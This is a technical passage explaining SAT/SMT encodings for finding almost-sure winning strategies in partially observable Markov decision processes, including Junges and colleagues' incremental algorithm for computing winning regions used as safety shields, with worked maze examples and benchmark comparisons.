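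If the formula is satisfiable for any $k$, the $A$ variables describe a winning strategy. If it is unsatisfiable for $k=|S|$, no memoryless strategy wins. For a smaller $k$, the formula may be unsatisfiable only because the paths are too short, so a user can start with a small $k$ and raise it. When a small $k$ is enough, the number of variables is linear in the number of states and the number of clauses is quadratic. Junges and colleagues call large values of $k$, which can make the formula too large to solve, practically intractable. They mention a proposal by Pandey and Rintanen to build special handling of such distance rankings into the solver.

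### The maze as a formula

Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 or cell 5 of the maze. The solver can satisfy the formula with the coin-tossing strategy from the first section, marking cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 as reached. Cells 1 and 5 are the farthest of these from the goal, at four steps, so the formula is satisfiable for $k=4$. For $k=3$, the formula is unsatisfiable even though a winning strategy exists.

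Now suppose the agent starts in cell 6 or 8. A SAT solver alternates between guessing values and deriving the values that follow from the clauses. Here it needs no guesses:

- Cells 6 and 8 are reached, and going south from them leads to a forbidden cell, so the strategy can't play south on "north, south".
- It has to play some action on that observation, so it plays only north.
- Cell 7 gives the same observation, so the agent never goes south from there either.
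- The only way into cell 10 is south from cell 7. No other cell has a path to the goal, and constraint 4 fails for cell 6.

This holds for every $k$, so no memoryless strategy wins from $\{6,8\}$. The exact method nevertheless found $\{6,8\}$ to be winning, because it is a subset of the winning set $\{6,7,8\}$. The memoryless agent lacks a record of having been in the top row.

### Adding memory states

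To provide such a record, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies search for a controller with a fixed number $\mu$ of memory states. In their definition, the memory state alone determines which actions the agent may play. Observations affect the choice of action only by changing the memory state. After the agent plays an action $\alpha$ and receives a new observation $z$, the controller moves from memory state $m$ to some $m'$. Both the action and the update may be random, and again it matters only which probabilities are zero.

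The encoding becomes one over pairs of a state and a memory state. $A_{m,\alpha}$ replaces the old action variables, $C_{s,m}$ and $P_{s,m,j}$ replace $C_s$ and $P_{s,j}$, and a new variable $M_{m,z,\alpha,m'}$ is true if the update from $m$ to $m'$ has positive probability. At least one update must be possible for every $m$, $z$ and $\alpha$. The closure constraint now reads

$$C_{s,m}\wedge A_{m,\alpha}\wedge M_{m,z,\alpha,m'}\rightarrow C_{s',m'}$$

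for every transition from $s$ to $s'$ under $\alpha$, with $z=\mathrm{obs}(s')$. The path constraint changes in the same way. The formula has $O(|S|\mu k+\mu^2|\mathcal Z||\mathcal A|)$ variables and $O(|S|^2\mu^2|\mathcal Z||\mathcal A|k)$ clauses, where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of observations. The problem stays NP-complete as long as $\mu$ grows at most polynomially with the size of the POMDP.

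Four memory states are enough for an agent that starts the maze in $\{6,7,8\}$:

| Memory state | Action | Next memory state, by new observation |
|---|---|---|
| N (start) | north | E on "east, south"; W on "west, south"; S on "east, west, south" |
| E | east | E on "east, west"; S on "east, west, south" |
| W | west | W on "east, west"; S on "east, west, south" |
| S | south | S |

The longest path to the goal has five steps, so $k=5$ suffices. The agent needs at least four memory states because it has to go east from cell 1, west from cell 5, north from cell 6 and south from cell 7. If two of these cells shared a memory state, the agent would sometimes pick an action that is unavailable or fatal.

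Junges and colleagues count memory differently from the 2016 definition. They copy the POMDP once per memory state and search for a memoryless strategy in the enlarged model, so the action depends on both the memory state and the observation. Two copies are enough for the maze, with the agent going north in the first and following the coin-tossing strategy in the second. Under the 2016 definition, a controller with one memory state chooses actions without using observations, so it is weaker than a memoryless strategy.

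The encoding can also require a deterministic controller by allowing only one action per memory state and one successor per update. The clauses should rule out any two actions both being true. The paper instead uses an exclusive "or" for every pair of actions, which no assignment can satisfy once there are three actions. A deterministic controller may need more memory because it can't choose at random when the right action is unknown.

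For $k\ge|S|\mu$, an unsatisfiable formula proves that no controller with $\mu$ memory states wins. A larger controller may still win, so the start isn't necessarily losing. In principle, raising $\mu$ to the number of reachable supports would settle the question, because the random strategy of the exact method needs only one memory state per reachable support. The SAT method relies on winning controllers that need fewer memory states than this. In the maze, four are enough, although 13 supports are reachable from $\{6,7,8\}$. The loops of prime length have no such small controller, because a winning controller needs about as many memory states as it has ticks to count.

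### Hallway, Escape and RockSample

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies tested the method on three families of grid problems modelled on well-known benchmarks. They generated the formulas with a Python script and ran the solver Minisat 2.2.0 on each for up to 30 minutes, using a 3.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor. They compared the method with the explicit graph-based program from the 2014 work on robotics problems, which constructs the reachable supports.

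In Hallway, a robot must reach a goal in a grid with barriers and deadly traps. It can move forward, turn left or turn right, but any action may fail and leave it where it was. It starts at a random place and sees only which of the neighbouring cells are blocked. In Escape, a robot must forever avoid a randomly moving pursuer, which it sees only in adjacent cells. RockSample models a planetary rover that needs two samples of good rocks. The rover learns whether a rock is good only by visiting the site, and sampling a bad rock destroys the rover.

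| | Hallway | Escape | RockSample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory states | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Path bound $k$ | 14–45 | 2 | 8 |
| Largest instance solved with SAT | 39,273 states, 1,157 s | 20,739 states, 505 s | 25,173 states, 79 s |
| Largest instance solved explicitly | 3,573 states, 129 s | 6,564 states, 689 s | 25,173 states, 197 s |
| SAT time on that last instance | 0.6 s | 60 s | 79 s |

On the largest instance of each problem that both programs finished, the SAT method was about 200 times as fast as the explicit program for Hallway, 11 times for Escape and 2.5 times for RockSample. The explicit program was slightly faster on an Escape instance with only 259 states. The SAT method failed to solve a Hallway instance with 47,581 states within 30 minutes. Minisat never used more than 5.6 GB of memory, while the explicit program was using about 30 GB when it ran out of time.

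The comparison favours the SAT method in two ways. The times don't include writing the formulas, and Minisat was given suitable values of $\mu$ and $k$ in advance. For Hallway, the researchers chose $k$ by inspecting each instance. A user with a new model would have to try several values, and each failed attempt also takes time. Proving that four memory states are too few for the largest Escape instance took 535 seconds, slightly longer than finding a controller with five. The explicit program needs no such values and solves a harder problem, deciding whether any strategy wins at all.

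The negative results are less certain than the positive ones. A controller that the solver finds is easy to check, but a proof that none exists requires $k\ge|S|\mu$ according to the theorem. This bound is 3,573 for the smallest Hallway instance with one memory state, and the experiment used $k=14$. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies justify such values by the number of memory states and the diameter of the graph, which is the greatest distance between two of its states. This isn't safe in general, since a winning strategy may have to take a longer route than the shortest one in the graph.

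They also conclude from the runs with $\mu=1$ that Hallway has no memoryless winning strategy. But by their own definition, those runs covered only controllers that ignore their observations, so a strategy that reacts to the current observation might still win.

### Newer ways to find a controller

An obvious way to improve the method is to avoid making the user guess $k$ and $\mu$. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no path bound. Its solver fixes the strategy's choices one at a time and regularly passes the partial strategy to the model checker Storm. Storm computes the best value the strategy could still achieve if the agent could choose freely, with full knowledge of the state, wherever no choice is fixed yet. If even this optimistic value is below the required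 threshold, the solver discards every completion of the partial strategy at once.

The threshold applies to the expected total reward. With a reward of one for reaching the goal and none elsewhere, a threshold of one requires the strategy to reach the goal almost surely. The method can also require that one strategy work in several versions of the environment, or that it satisfy further constraints on its form. But the user still fixes the memory size, and the strategies are deterministic. In the maze, no deterministic memoryless strategy wins from both ends of the top row, so this method would need a second memory state. The 2016 formula doesn't need one because it allows strategies that choose actions at random.

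*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller grow as needed. The method queries a sampling-based planner for its actions after various histories and builds the smallest controller that matches these actions. Storm then calculates how safe this controller is. If it isn't safe enough, Storm returns a set of paths that lead to bad states, and the program looks for a point on them where the controller and the planner choose different actions. It adds that case to its table and builds a larger controller. The search is certain to end if the planner follows a sufficiently safe strategy that fits into a finite controller.

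The planner's advice may be wrong, but any controller that passes the check is correct. However, the check only guarantees that the probability of staying safe is above some threshold below one. In the paper's example, a robot on a small grid has to stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right and soon leaves the grid. The second has four memory states and, with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, reaches a place where it can stay safe forever. That meets the requirement, but a shield for a reach-avoid specification couldn't accept it. The paper also proves that a single finite-memory strategy stays safe with probability one from every belief where this is possible, which fits the result that tracking the support is enough.

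Choosing how much memory to allow is harder for such thresholds than for probability one. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), a paper on planning for temporal-logic goals, argues against fixed-size controllers because their performance depends heavily on the size and the smallest sufficient size is undecidable. For almost-sure reaching, the smallest size is computable, at least in principle, because the number of supports limits how many sizes the search has to try.

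In multi-environment MDPs, only the version of the environment is hidden. For these, *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) shows that a deterministic winning strategy needs at most $m\cdot n\cdot 2^n$ memory states, where $m$ is the number of positions and $n$ the number of versions. This is far below the general exponential bound, but for a thousand positions and five versions it is still 160,000, too many for a formula whose size grows with $\mu^2$.

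A strategy found by any method that checks only the graph remains winning if the transition probabilities are wrong or change over time, as long as the same transitions are possible and their probabilities stay above some positive bound. If an adversary can make some transitions impossible, the problem becomes a game. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that almost-sure reaching is still EXPTIME-complete if the adversary, who picks the probabilities at each step from a given range, sees the full state. If the adversary also has only partial observations, it is unknown whether the problem is decidable.

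### Choosing the sensors together with the strategy

So far the model has fixed the observations, but an engineer who is still designing the robot can choose them, and better sensors can replace memory. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) extends the SAT encoding to this case. The extended encoding leaves the observations of some or all states open, and the solver checks whether at most $\nu$ additional observations and $\mu$ memory states are enough to win. A new variable $O_{s,z}$ is true if state $s$ can produce observation $z$, and it is a further condition in the closure and path constraints. The problem remains NP-complete for fixed $\mu$ and $\nu$. Designers can add clauses for physical limits, such as two states that no available sensor can distinguish.

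The paper's simplest example is a row of three cells with a treasure in the last. The agent has to move right twice and then grab the treasure, and it loses if it grabs too early or hits a wall. If all cells look alike, it needs three memory states to count its moves. If the last cell looks different, two are enough, because the agent can move right until the observation changes and then grab.

The benchmarks have far more observations than a winning agent needs. The smallest Escape instance originally has 179, but five are enough with five memory states, four with eight, and three with twelve. In Hallway, two observations are enough instead of the original 16, with three memory states on the smallest grid and four on the larger ones. The search is slower when the observations are not fixed in advance. An Escape instance with 10,003 states took 1,519 seconds with five memory states, compared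 with 113 seconds in the 2016 experiments, where the observations were fixed.

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with costs that Konsta and colleagues introduced. The task is to find observations under which a memoryless strategy keeps the expected cost of reaching the goal below a threshold. The expected cost is infinite unless the agent reaches the goal with probability one, so the strategy in every solution is almost-sure.

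In a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, sensors on the other two cells of the right-hand column are enough to achieve the best possible average of 2.25 steps. The agent moves down when a sensor detects it and right otherwise. The result depends on what the sensors distinguish as well as how many there are. On a line of five cells with the goal in the middle, suppose two colours show the agent's distance from the goal but not which side it is on. Every deterministic memoryless strategy then has an infinite expected number of steps, because the two cells next to the goal have the same colour but require opposite moves. If the two colours show the side instead, the agent can always move towards the goal.

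Costs make the exact action probabilities matter again, so for random strategies the problem changes from NP-complete to ETR-complete. The class ETR covers questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions. Zvizdenco and colleagues use an SMT solver, which can handle such arithmetic. They represent yes/no choices as true/false variables and split the POMDP into simpler parts, which lets their program handle instances three orders of magnitude larger than the earlier program could and run five orders of magnitude faster.

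A minimal set of sensors for one strategy is not necessarily a good basis for a shield. Coarser observations put more states into each support, and the shield can allow only actions that are acceptable in all of those states.

### Why one controller makes a poor shield

A winning controller provides a kind of shield, since an agent that plays only the controller's actions never enters a bad state. Junges and colleagues argue that this isn't good enough for a learner because someone has to choose the memory size and path bound in advance, and the method is practical only if a small memory suffices. It also returns a single strategy for a single starting situation, so the learner may never see important parts of the environment, and its final performance suffers.

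In the maze, the maximal winning region leaves the agent 13 choices of action in total across the six situations where it knows that it is in cell 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. The coin-tossing strategy for $\{1,5\}$ permits just eight of them. In cell 3, for instance, it allows only south, although going east or west is just as safe and the agent could still reach the goal afterwards. If there were a reward in cell 4, an agent coming from cell 1 could never learn about it.

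Any winning strategy satisfies the formula, so the solver doesn't favor strategies that allow many actions. Even the most permissive memoryless strategy allows only 11 of the 13 choices. It can't allow south in cell 1 or cell 5, because the agent would arrive in cell 6 or 8, observe "north, south", and might continue south as it does in cell 7. An agent that tracks its support would turn back.

The controller also covers only the situations it was made for. If the agent starts in $\{6,8\}$ instead of $\{1,5\}$, the user needs a new formula and perhaps more memory. But from $\{6,8\}$, one move north leads to cell 1 or cell 5, where the first strategy already wins. Junges and colleagues build their incremental algorithm on this observation. The algorithm reuses strategies it has already found as shortcuts to extend the winning region step by step.

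## Growing a winning region through repeated solver calls

The one-shot encoding of Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies tests whether a small strategy wins from one given start. Junges and colleagues keep most of this encoding but do not fix the start. The solver may return any strategy that wins from at least one support that no earlier strategy covers. The program stores the new supports, lets later strategies continue with earlier ones, and calls the solver again. It stops when the solver proves that nothing more can be added.

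The user no longer has to choose a memory size or a path length. Leaving the start open also helps the solver, because it can begin with the parts of the winning region that are easiest to find. These are often close to the goal, and once the solver has found them, an agent farther away only has to reach one of them.

### One assignment, many supports

In the one-shot encoding, the solver may set $C_s$ to true even for states $s$ that the system never reaches. The incremental algorithm uses these extra marks. The constraints ensure that the strategy wins from every marked state, so each mark may enlarge the region.

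The strategy treats all marked states with the same observation $z$ alike, so it wins from all of them at once. The set

$$B_z=\{\,s : C_s \text{ is true and } \mathrm{obs}(s)=z\,\}$$

is therefore a winning support. One satisfying assignment provides such a support for every observation that has a marked state.

For each observation $z$, the program keeps a list $\mathrm{Win}(z)$ of winning supports, each stored as a bit vector. As in the exact method, it needs only the largest ones. Initially, $\mathrm{Win}(z)$ contains only the set of goal states with observation $z$, if there are any. After each successful call, the program adds the new sets $B_z$ to these lists.

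### Continuing with a known strategy

Junges and colleagues first describe shortcuts as a change to the POMDP. After the solver finds a strategy $\sigma$, the program gives every state a new action, "follow $\sigma$ from here on". This action leads straight to a goal if $\sigma$ is known to win from that state, and to a bad state otherwise.

The new action doesn't change which supports are winning, because an agent that wins by using it could also win by following $\sigma$ step by step. But it lets memoryless strategies win from more supports. Without it, an agent that has to act one way now and another way later on the same observation needs memory to track which phase it is in. The shortcut replaces the whole later phase with one action, so the agent doesn't need that memory.

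Each strategy needs its own shortcut, as the look-alike states $s_1$ and $s_2$ from the section on the exact method show. The sets $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ are both winning, but $\{s_1,s_2\}$ is not. If one shared action led to the goal from every state that is winning on its own, $\{s_1,s_2\}$ would wrongly appear to be winning. With separate shortcuts, the agent must choose one without knowing its state, and either choice counts as fatal in one of the two states.

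Adding actions in this way requires the program to build a new encoding every round, and it still misses some simple plans. Suppose cells $p$ and $q$ look alike, and the agent must go east from $p$ to reach $q$, then south from $q$ to reach the goal. Going east from $q$ or south from $p$ is fatal. The first round finds $\{q\}$. In the second round, a memoryless strategy for $\{p\}$ would have to go east in $p$ and take the shortcut in $q$, which it can't do because both cells give the same observation. Junges and colleagues therefore leave the POMDP unchanged and write into the formula both the shortcuts and the option to act once more and then switch.

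### The constraints

The encoding keeps the variables $C_s$ and the action variables of the one-shot method. It replaces the path variables $P_{s,j}$ and adds variables for switching.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A_{z,\alpha}$ | the new strategy may play action $\alpha$ on observation $z$ |
| $C_s$ | the new strategy covers state $s$ |
| $F_z$ | on observation $z$, the agent plays one more action and then switches to a stored strategy |
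| $D_s$ | the agent may be in state $s$ right after switching |
| $I_z$ | the number of the set in $\mathrm{Win}(z)$ whose strategy the agent follows if it observes $z$ right after switching |
| $R_s$ | the rank of state $s$, a real number that falls along some path to the goal |
| $U_z$ | the new strategy wins from a support with observation $z$ that $\mathrm{Win}(z)$ doesn't cover |

In the following constraints, $z$ is the observation of $s$, and $s'$ stands for any state to which action $\alpha$ may lead from $s$.

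1. The strategy plays at least one action on every observation, $\bigvee_\alpha A_{z,\alpha}$. For bad states, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are both false.
2. Until the agent switches, it stays in covered states: $C_s\wedge A_{z,\alpha}\wedge\neg F_z\rightarrow C_{s'}$.
3. If it switches after the next action, the formula marks the states where it may arrive: $C_s\wedge A_{z,\alpha}\wedge F_z\rightarrow D_{s'}$.
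4. In each of these states a stored strategy must take over, so $D_s\rightarrow I_z>0$ and $I_z\le|\mathrm{Win}(z)|$. This strategy must win from the state, so $D_s\rightarrow I_z\ne i$ whenever $s$ is not in the $i$-th set of $\mathrm{Win}(z)$.
5. Every covered state that is not a goal either has a possible successor of lower rank or is one where the agent switches after acting:

$$C_s\rightarrow F_z\vee\bigvee_{\alpha}\Bigl(A_{z,\alpha}\wedge\bigvee_{s'}R_s>R_{s'}\Bigr)$$

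6. The strategy adds something new: $\bigvee_z U_z$. If $\mathrm{Win}(z)$ is empty, any covered state with observation $z$ makes $U_z$ true. Otherwise the covered states must not all fit into one stored set:

$$U_z\leftrightarrow\bigwedge_{X\in\mathrm{Win}(z)}\ \bigvee_{s\notin X,\ \mathrm{obs}(s)=z}C_s$$

Constraint 4 does what the separate shortcut actions did before. All states with observation $z$ share the index $I_z$, so those the agent may reach after switching must all lie in a single stored set. Suppose the program has stored $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ in the example above, and the solver tries to cover both states by playing $a$ and then switching. The agent may still be in either state, so $D_{s_1}$ and $D_{s_2}$ are both true. $D_{s_2}$ rules out the index of $\{s_1\}$, and $D_{s_1}$ rules out the index of $\{s_2\}$, so no index is left.

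The shared index is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose a visible state $u$ leads to $s_1$ and another visible state $v$ leads to $s_2$. An agent that comes from $u$ knows it is in $s_1$, but the formula has only one index for the observation that $s_1$ and $s_2$ share. The solver therefore can't use the shortcuts for $u$ and $v$ in the same round. It can find $\{u\}$ in one round and $\{v\}$ in the next, so the restriction slows the computation but doesn't make the region smaller.

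The ranks in constraint 5 make the path bound $k$ unnecessary. For 10,000 states and $k=30$, the one-shot encoding needs 300,000 path variables. The new encoding needs one rank per state, or 10,000 in total, however long the paths are. Only the order of the ranks matters. A set of comparisons such as $R_s>R_{s'}$ has a solution exactly when the comparisons don't form a cycle, so a strategy that only leads the agent in circles cannot satisfy the constraint.

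Formulas that combine true/false variables with comparisons of this kind belong to difference logic. A plain SAT solver can't process them, so Junges and colleagues use the SMT solver z3.

### Two rounds in the maze

In the maze, the program starts with $\{10\}$ as the only stored set. The solver may then return the coin-tossing strategy from the first section, with no switching at all:

| Observation | Actions | Covered cells | Rank |
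|---|---|---|---|
| east, south | east | 1 | 4 |
| east, west | east or west | 2, 4 | 3 |
| east, west, south | south | 3 | 2 |
| west, south | west | 5 | 4 |
| north, south | south | 7 | 1 |
| north | none needed | 10 | 0 |

The sets $\{1\}$, $\{2,4\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{5\}$ and $\{7\}$ are new, so $U_z$ is true for five of the six observations. With $\{10\}$ and the subsets $\{2\}$ and $\{4\}$, the region now contains eight of the 14 winning supports.

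In the second round, constraint 6 leaves few possibilities. The stored sets for the top row already contain every cell with the observations in question. On the observation "north", only the forbidden cells 9 and 11 are missing. The solver therefore has to cover cell 6 or cell 8, and the strategy can't play south on "north, south", because that leads to cell 9 or 11. The one-shot encoding failed for $\{6,8\}$ at this same point.

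With shortcuts, the solver can set $F_z$ to true for "north, south". The agent goes north once, arrives in cell 1, 3 or 5, and switches. $D_1$, $D_3$ and $D_5$ are true, and each of the three cells' observations has one stored set that contains its cell. The solver can therefore cover cells 6, 7 and 8 together, and the program replaces $\{7\}$ with $\{6,7,8\}$.

An agent that follows this strategy from cell 6 may later enter cell 7 and observe "north, south" for the second time. It then goes south because it is now following the strategy from the first round. The switch takes the place of a memory state, so the result is the controller with two memory states described earlier for the enlarged model, but nobody had to specify the number of memory states in advance.

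Other assignments would have the same effect. For instance, the agent could continue with the new strategy along the top row and switch only when it goes south from cell 3, using the stored set $\{7\}$.

A third call finds nothing. The stored sets are $\{1\}$, $\{2,4\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{5\}$, $\{6,7,8\}$ and $\{10\}$, the same six that the exact method keeps. Another run might find only $\{7\}$ in the first round, then $\{3\}$, then $\{2\}$, and so on. It would take more rounds but end with the same region, because adding shortcuts never invalidates a strategy that was possible before.

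### Soundness and termination

Junges and colleagues use the constraints to prove that the stored supports are winning after every round. At the start, the stored supports contain only goals, so they are winning. The proof then assumes that all stored supports are winning and considers a new satisfying assignment, with the agent starting in any covered state.

Constraint 2 keeps the agent in covered states until it switches, and constraint 1 ensures that none of these states is bad. When the agent switches, constraint 3 marks the state it reaches, and constraint 4 provides a stored strategy that wins from that state. The remaining question is whether the agent could go on forever without reaching a goal or switching.

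By constraint 5, each covered state is a goal, a state where the agent switches, or a state with a possible successor of lower rank. A path along falling ranks can't visit a state twice, so it reaches a goal or a switch in fewer than $|S|$ steps. From every covered state, the agent therefore has a positive probability of reaching a goal or a switch within $|S|$ steps. As in the proof for the exact method, it follows that the agent eventually reaches one with probability one. The new sets are therefore winning, and the same argument applies to the next round.

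The algorithm ranks hidden states rather than supports, so it avoids both errors of the plain support graph. In the earlier example of a goal $g$ that looks like the state $s$ before it, the solver can choose $R_s>R_g$.

A set of winning supports can still be useless for a shield. In the maze, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are both winning, so together they form a winning region by definition. But an agent confined to this region can only move back and forth between the two cells. Junges and colleagues call a region productive if the agent can always reach a goal without risking a step outside the region. The incremental algorithm only produces productive regions, because it stores the support from which the strategy starts together with the supports along the way. A user can therefore interrupt the program after any round and build a shield from what it has found.

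The algorithm terminates because the number of supports is finite and each round adds at least one. Within a round, the agent follows a memoryless rule and can switch to the rule of an earlier round, so a strategy found in round $m$ needs at most $m$ memory states, plus one for having reached a goal. Strategies can therefore become more complicated in later rounds, although the formula for each round describes only one memoryless rule and a switch.

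### Fewer and cheaper solver calls

The basic loop calls the solver once for every extension of the region and rebuilds the formula each time. Junges and colleagues improve it in several ways.

Polynomial-time graph searches handle part of the computation without the solver. The program first looks for states from which even an agent that knew the exact state would risk disaster whatever it did. No winning support can contain such a state. It then looks for states from which the system reaches a goal with probability one whatever the agent does, and treats these as goals. Finally, it searches for winning observations, where an observation $z$ is winning if the set of all states that show it is a winning support. The program adds $z$ if a single action leads from every one of these states into states that it has already found to be safe in this sense. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

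These searches find nothing at the start of the maze. But after the first round, all four observations of the top row are winning, and going north from cells 6, 7 and 8 always leads to the top row. The graph search then adds $\{6,7,8\}$ by itself, so the second solver round described above is unnecessary.

The program also tries to extend each strategy before it updates the region. In the second round, for example, the solver might have covered only cell 6, since that is enough to satisfy constraint 6. The program then fixes the action choices that led to the new support, here going north on "north, south", and calls the solver again to find more states that fit them. This search has fewer open choices than a fresh one and may add cells 7 and 8. Because the program doesn't fix which actions the strategy leaves out, an extension can also allow more actions.

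Larger sets also help in later rounds. A strategy that may arrive in either cell 2 or cell 4 right after switching can use a shortcut if the program stores $\{2,4\}$, but not if it stores $\{2\}$ and $\{4\}$ separately.

Most of the formula stays the same from one round to the next. Modern SMT solvers keep their constraints on a stack, to which a program can add (or "push") constraints and from which it can remove (or "pop") the most recent ones. The solver can then reuse what it has derived from the constraints that remain. The program arranges them by how long they stay valid:

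1. At the bottom are the constraints that describe the POMDP, which never change.
2. Above them are the constraints that describe the stored sets. If state $s$ isn't in the $i$-th set now, it won't be later, so these constraints also stay valid when the region grows.
3. On top is constraint 6, the demand for a new support, which becomes outdated as soon as the solver has met it.

After each success, the program pops the top layer, adds constraints for the new sets and pushes a new version of constraint 6. The upper limit on $I_z$ doesn't fit this scheme as written, because it has to rise with every stored set. Junges and colleagues mention minor reformulations that make the encoding more incremental, but don't give the details. The program occasionally rebuilds the whole formula to remove constraints that no longer serve a purpose, such as those left by a stored set that a larger one has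 replaced.

Another change makes the shortcuts more flexible. In the encoding above, the agent decides to switch before it knows where its next action leads, so it can switch only if every possible successor lies in a stored set. The improved version also lets the agent switch immediately after receiving an observation. If only some successors lie in a stored set, it can take the shortcut from those and continue with the new strategy from the others.

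The same program can check whether a given start is winning. At the beginning of each round, it temporarily sets $C_s$ to true for all starting states and calls the solver. If the call succeeds, the program can stop without computing the rest of the region. In the first round, when there are hardly any shortcuts, this query is close to the one-shot method. The query succeeds at once for a start in $\{1,5\}$, but for $\{6,7,8\}$ it succeeds only after the program has found the strategy for the top row.

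Junges and colleagues built the algorithm on top of the model checker Storm. Their pseudocode omits some details, and they refer readers to the program for these. They archived the supplementary material as *Experiments for 'Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs'* (2021).

### Where growth from below stops early

The final region contains only winning supports, but it may not contain all of them. The following example has two look-alike states $x$ and $y$, a visible goal and a visible bad state:

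| Action | From $x$ | From $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | goal with probability 1/2, otherwise $y$ | bad state |
| $b$ | bad state | goal with probability 1/2, otherwise $x$ |

An agent that knows it is in $x$ can win. It plays $a$, and if it doesn't reach the goal, it knows it is in $y$. It then plays $b$, and if that also fails, it is back in $x$. The probability that it still hasn't reached the goal after $n$ moves is $2^{-n}$, so alternating between $a$ and $b$ wins almost surely. The same plan works from $\{y\}$ if the agent begins with $b$. From $\{x,y\}$ no strategy wins, because either action may lead to the bad state.

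The incremental algorithm begins with the goal as the only stored set. Suppose the solver tries to cover $x$:

- Playing $b$ would lead from $x$ to the bad state, so the strategy plays only $a$ on the observation that $x$ and $y$ share.
- If the agent doesn't switch after this action, constraint 2 makes the solver cover $y$ too. But the strategy also plays $a$ in $y$, which leads to the bad state.
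- If the agent does switch, it may arrive in $y$, and constraint 4 requires a stored set that contains $y$. There isn't one yet.

Covering $y$ fails in the same way, with the roles exchanged. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the algorithm stops in its first round without finding either support. The graph searches don't help, because in either state a wrong action is fatal, and no action is safe in both.

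Each support could serve as a shortcut for the other, but neither can be added first. The exact method avoids this problem because it starts with both supports in the set and deletes supports instead of adding them. When it examines $\{x\}$, $\{y\}$ is still in the set, and vice versa. Both have a path to the goal, so the method keeps them and deletes only $\{x,y\}$.

The maximal winning region is the greatest fixpoint of the exact method's operation. The incremental algorithm approaches it from below and stops at the smallest fixpoint of its own, more limited operation. Junges and colleagues point out that a solver-based method working from above would have to prove, for each support it deletes, that none of the doubly exponentially many strategies wins. The exact method needs no such proofs because it builds the graph of supports and states, which the incremental algorithm is designed to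 avoid.

The failure occurs only when two conditions hold together. First, winning from $\{x\}$ depends on winning from $\{y\}$ and vice versa. Such a cycle alone is harmless. For example, cells 1 and 2 of the maze also lead to each other under the coin-tossing strategy, but they look different, so one memoryless strategy can cover both in the same round. Second, the agent needs different actions on the same observation. This is also harmless without a cycle. If $b$ always led from $y$ to the goal, the algorithm could find $\{y\}$ in the first round and $\{x\}$ in the second.

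The algorithm fails on the combination because its strategies can switch only a limited number of times. Each switch leads to a strategy from an earlier round, so there can't be more switches than rounds. An agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ has to change its action after every failure, and the number of failures has no limit. Any strategy with a limited number of switches therefore has a positive probability of using them all before it reaches the goal.

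A long chain of dependencies without a cycle only makes the algorithm slow. In the loops of prime length from the section on the exact method, the agent must count until the system is in the last place of whichever loop it entered. The incremental algorithm can first find the support in which the system is already in that place, then the support one tick earlier, from which the agent ticks once and switches, and so on backwards. For loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the solver must succeed at least 31 times before the region contains the start. For loops whose lengths are the first ten primes, it must succeed more than six billion times.

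### One bit of memory and its price

The example with $x$ and $y$ becomes easy if the agent has one bit of memory. As in the one-shot method, the program then works on an enlarged model with one copy of the POMDP per memory state. The agent sees its current memory state, and each of its actions also sets the next memory state.

| Memory state | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | 1 |
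| 1 | $b$ | 0 |

Here $x_0$ means state $x$ with memory state 0, and the other states are written the same way. The solver can cover $x_0$ and $y_1$ together. From $x_0$, action $a$ leads to the goal or to $y_1$, and from $y_1$, action $b$ leads to the goal or back to $x_0$. Since both states can reach the goal in one step, both can have rank 1 if the goal has rank 0. The agent can now tell the two states apart because it observes the memory bit. The first round therefore finds $\{x_0\}$ and $\{y_1\}$. The agent may choose its initial memory state, so $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ are winning in the original POMDP.

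The larger model also has the states $x_1$ and $y_0$, and the algorithm does extra work to find that $\{x_1\}$ and $\{y_0\}$ are winning. From $y_0$, for example, the agent can play $b$, set its memory to 0 and use the shortcut for $\{x_0\}$. Finding these sets does not enlarge the winning region of the original model.

In general, $m$ memory states correspond to $\log_2 m$ bits and make the POMDP $m$ times as large. The number of supports also grows by a factor of $m$, since each support occurs once for every memory state. The number of transitions can grow by a factor of $m^2$, because the agent may move from any memory state to any other. The larger version of the benchmark in which a robot keeps its distance from patrols has 33,949 transitions, and eight memory states would increase this to about 2.2 million.

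The number of strategies grows even faster. In the small example, a memoryless strategy has three possible sets of actions for the observation that $x$ and $y$ share: $a$ alone, $b$ alone, or both. With one bit of memory, there are two such observations, each with four actions, counting the choice of the next memory state. Each observation then has 15 possible nonempty sets of actions, which gives $15^2=225$ combinations.

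With one memory state per support, the incremental method becomes complete, as the one-shot method does, but Junges and colleagues acknowledge that this version suffers from the same blow-up as the exact method. A practical compromise would be to run the algorithm without extra memory first and add a bit only if the region seems too small. The sets already found would still be useful, since a support that is winning without the extra bit is winning in both copies. But the user would again have to decide how much memory to try, the choice the incremental algorithm was meant to remove.

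Junges and colleagues report that on their benchmarks the incremental algorithm found the maximal region without extra memory. The exact computation could directly confirm this only on the three instances it finished. The benchmarks are grid worlds, and other models could contain cycles like the one between $x$ and $y$.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds shields based on precomputed winning regions to POMCP, a planner that chooses actions by sampling possible futures. The paper describes one of these shields as based on the maximal winning region of the whole model. If the region comes from the incremental algorithm, the shield is just as safe but may block some actions that the maximal region would allow.

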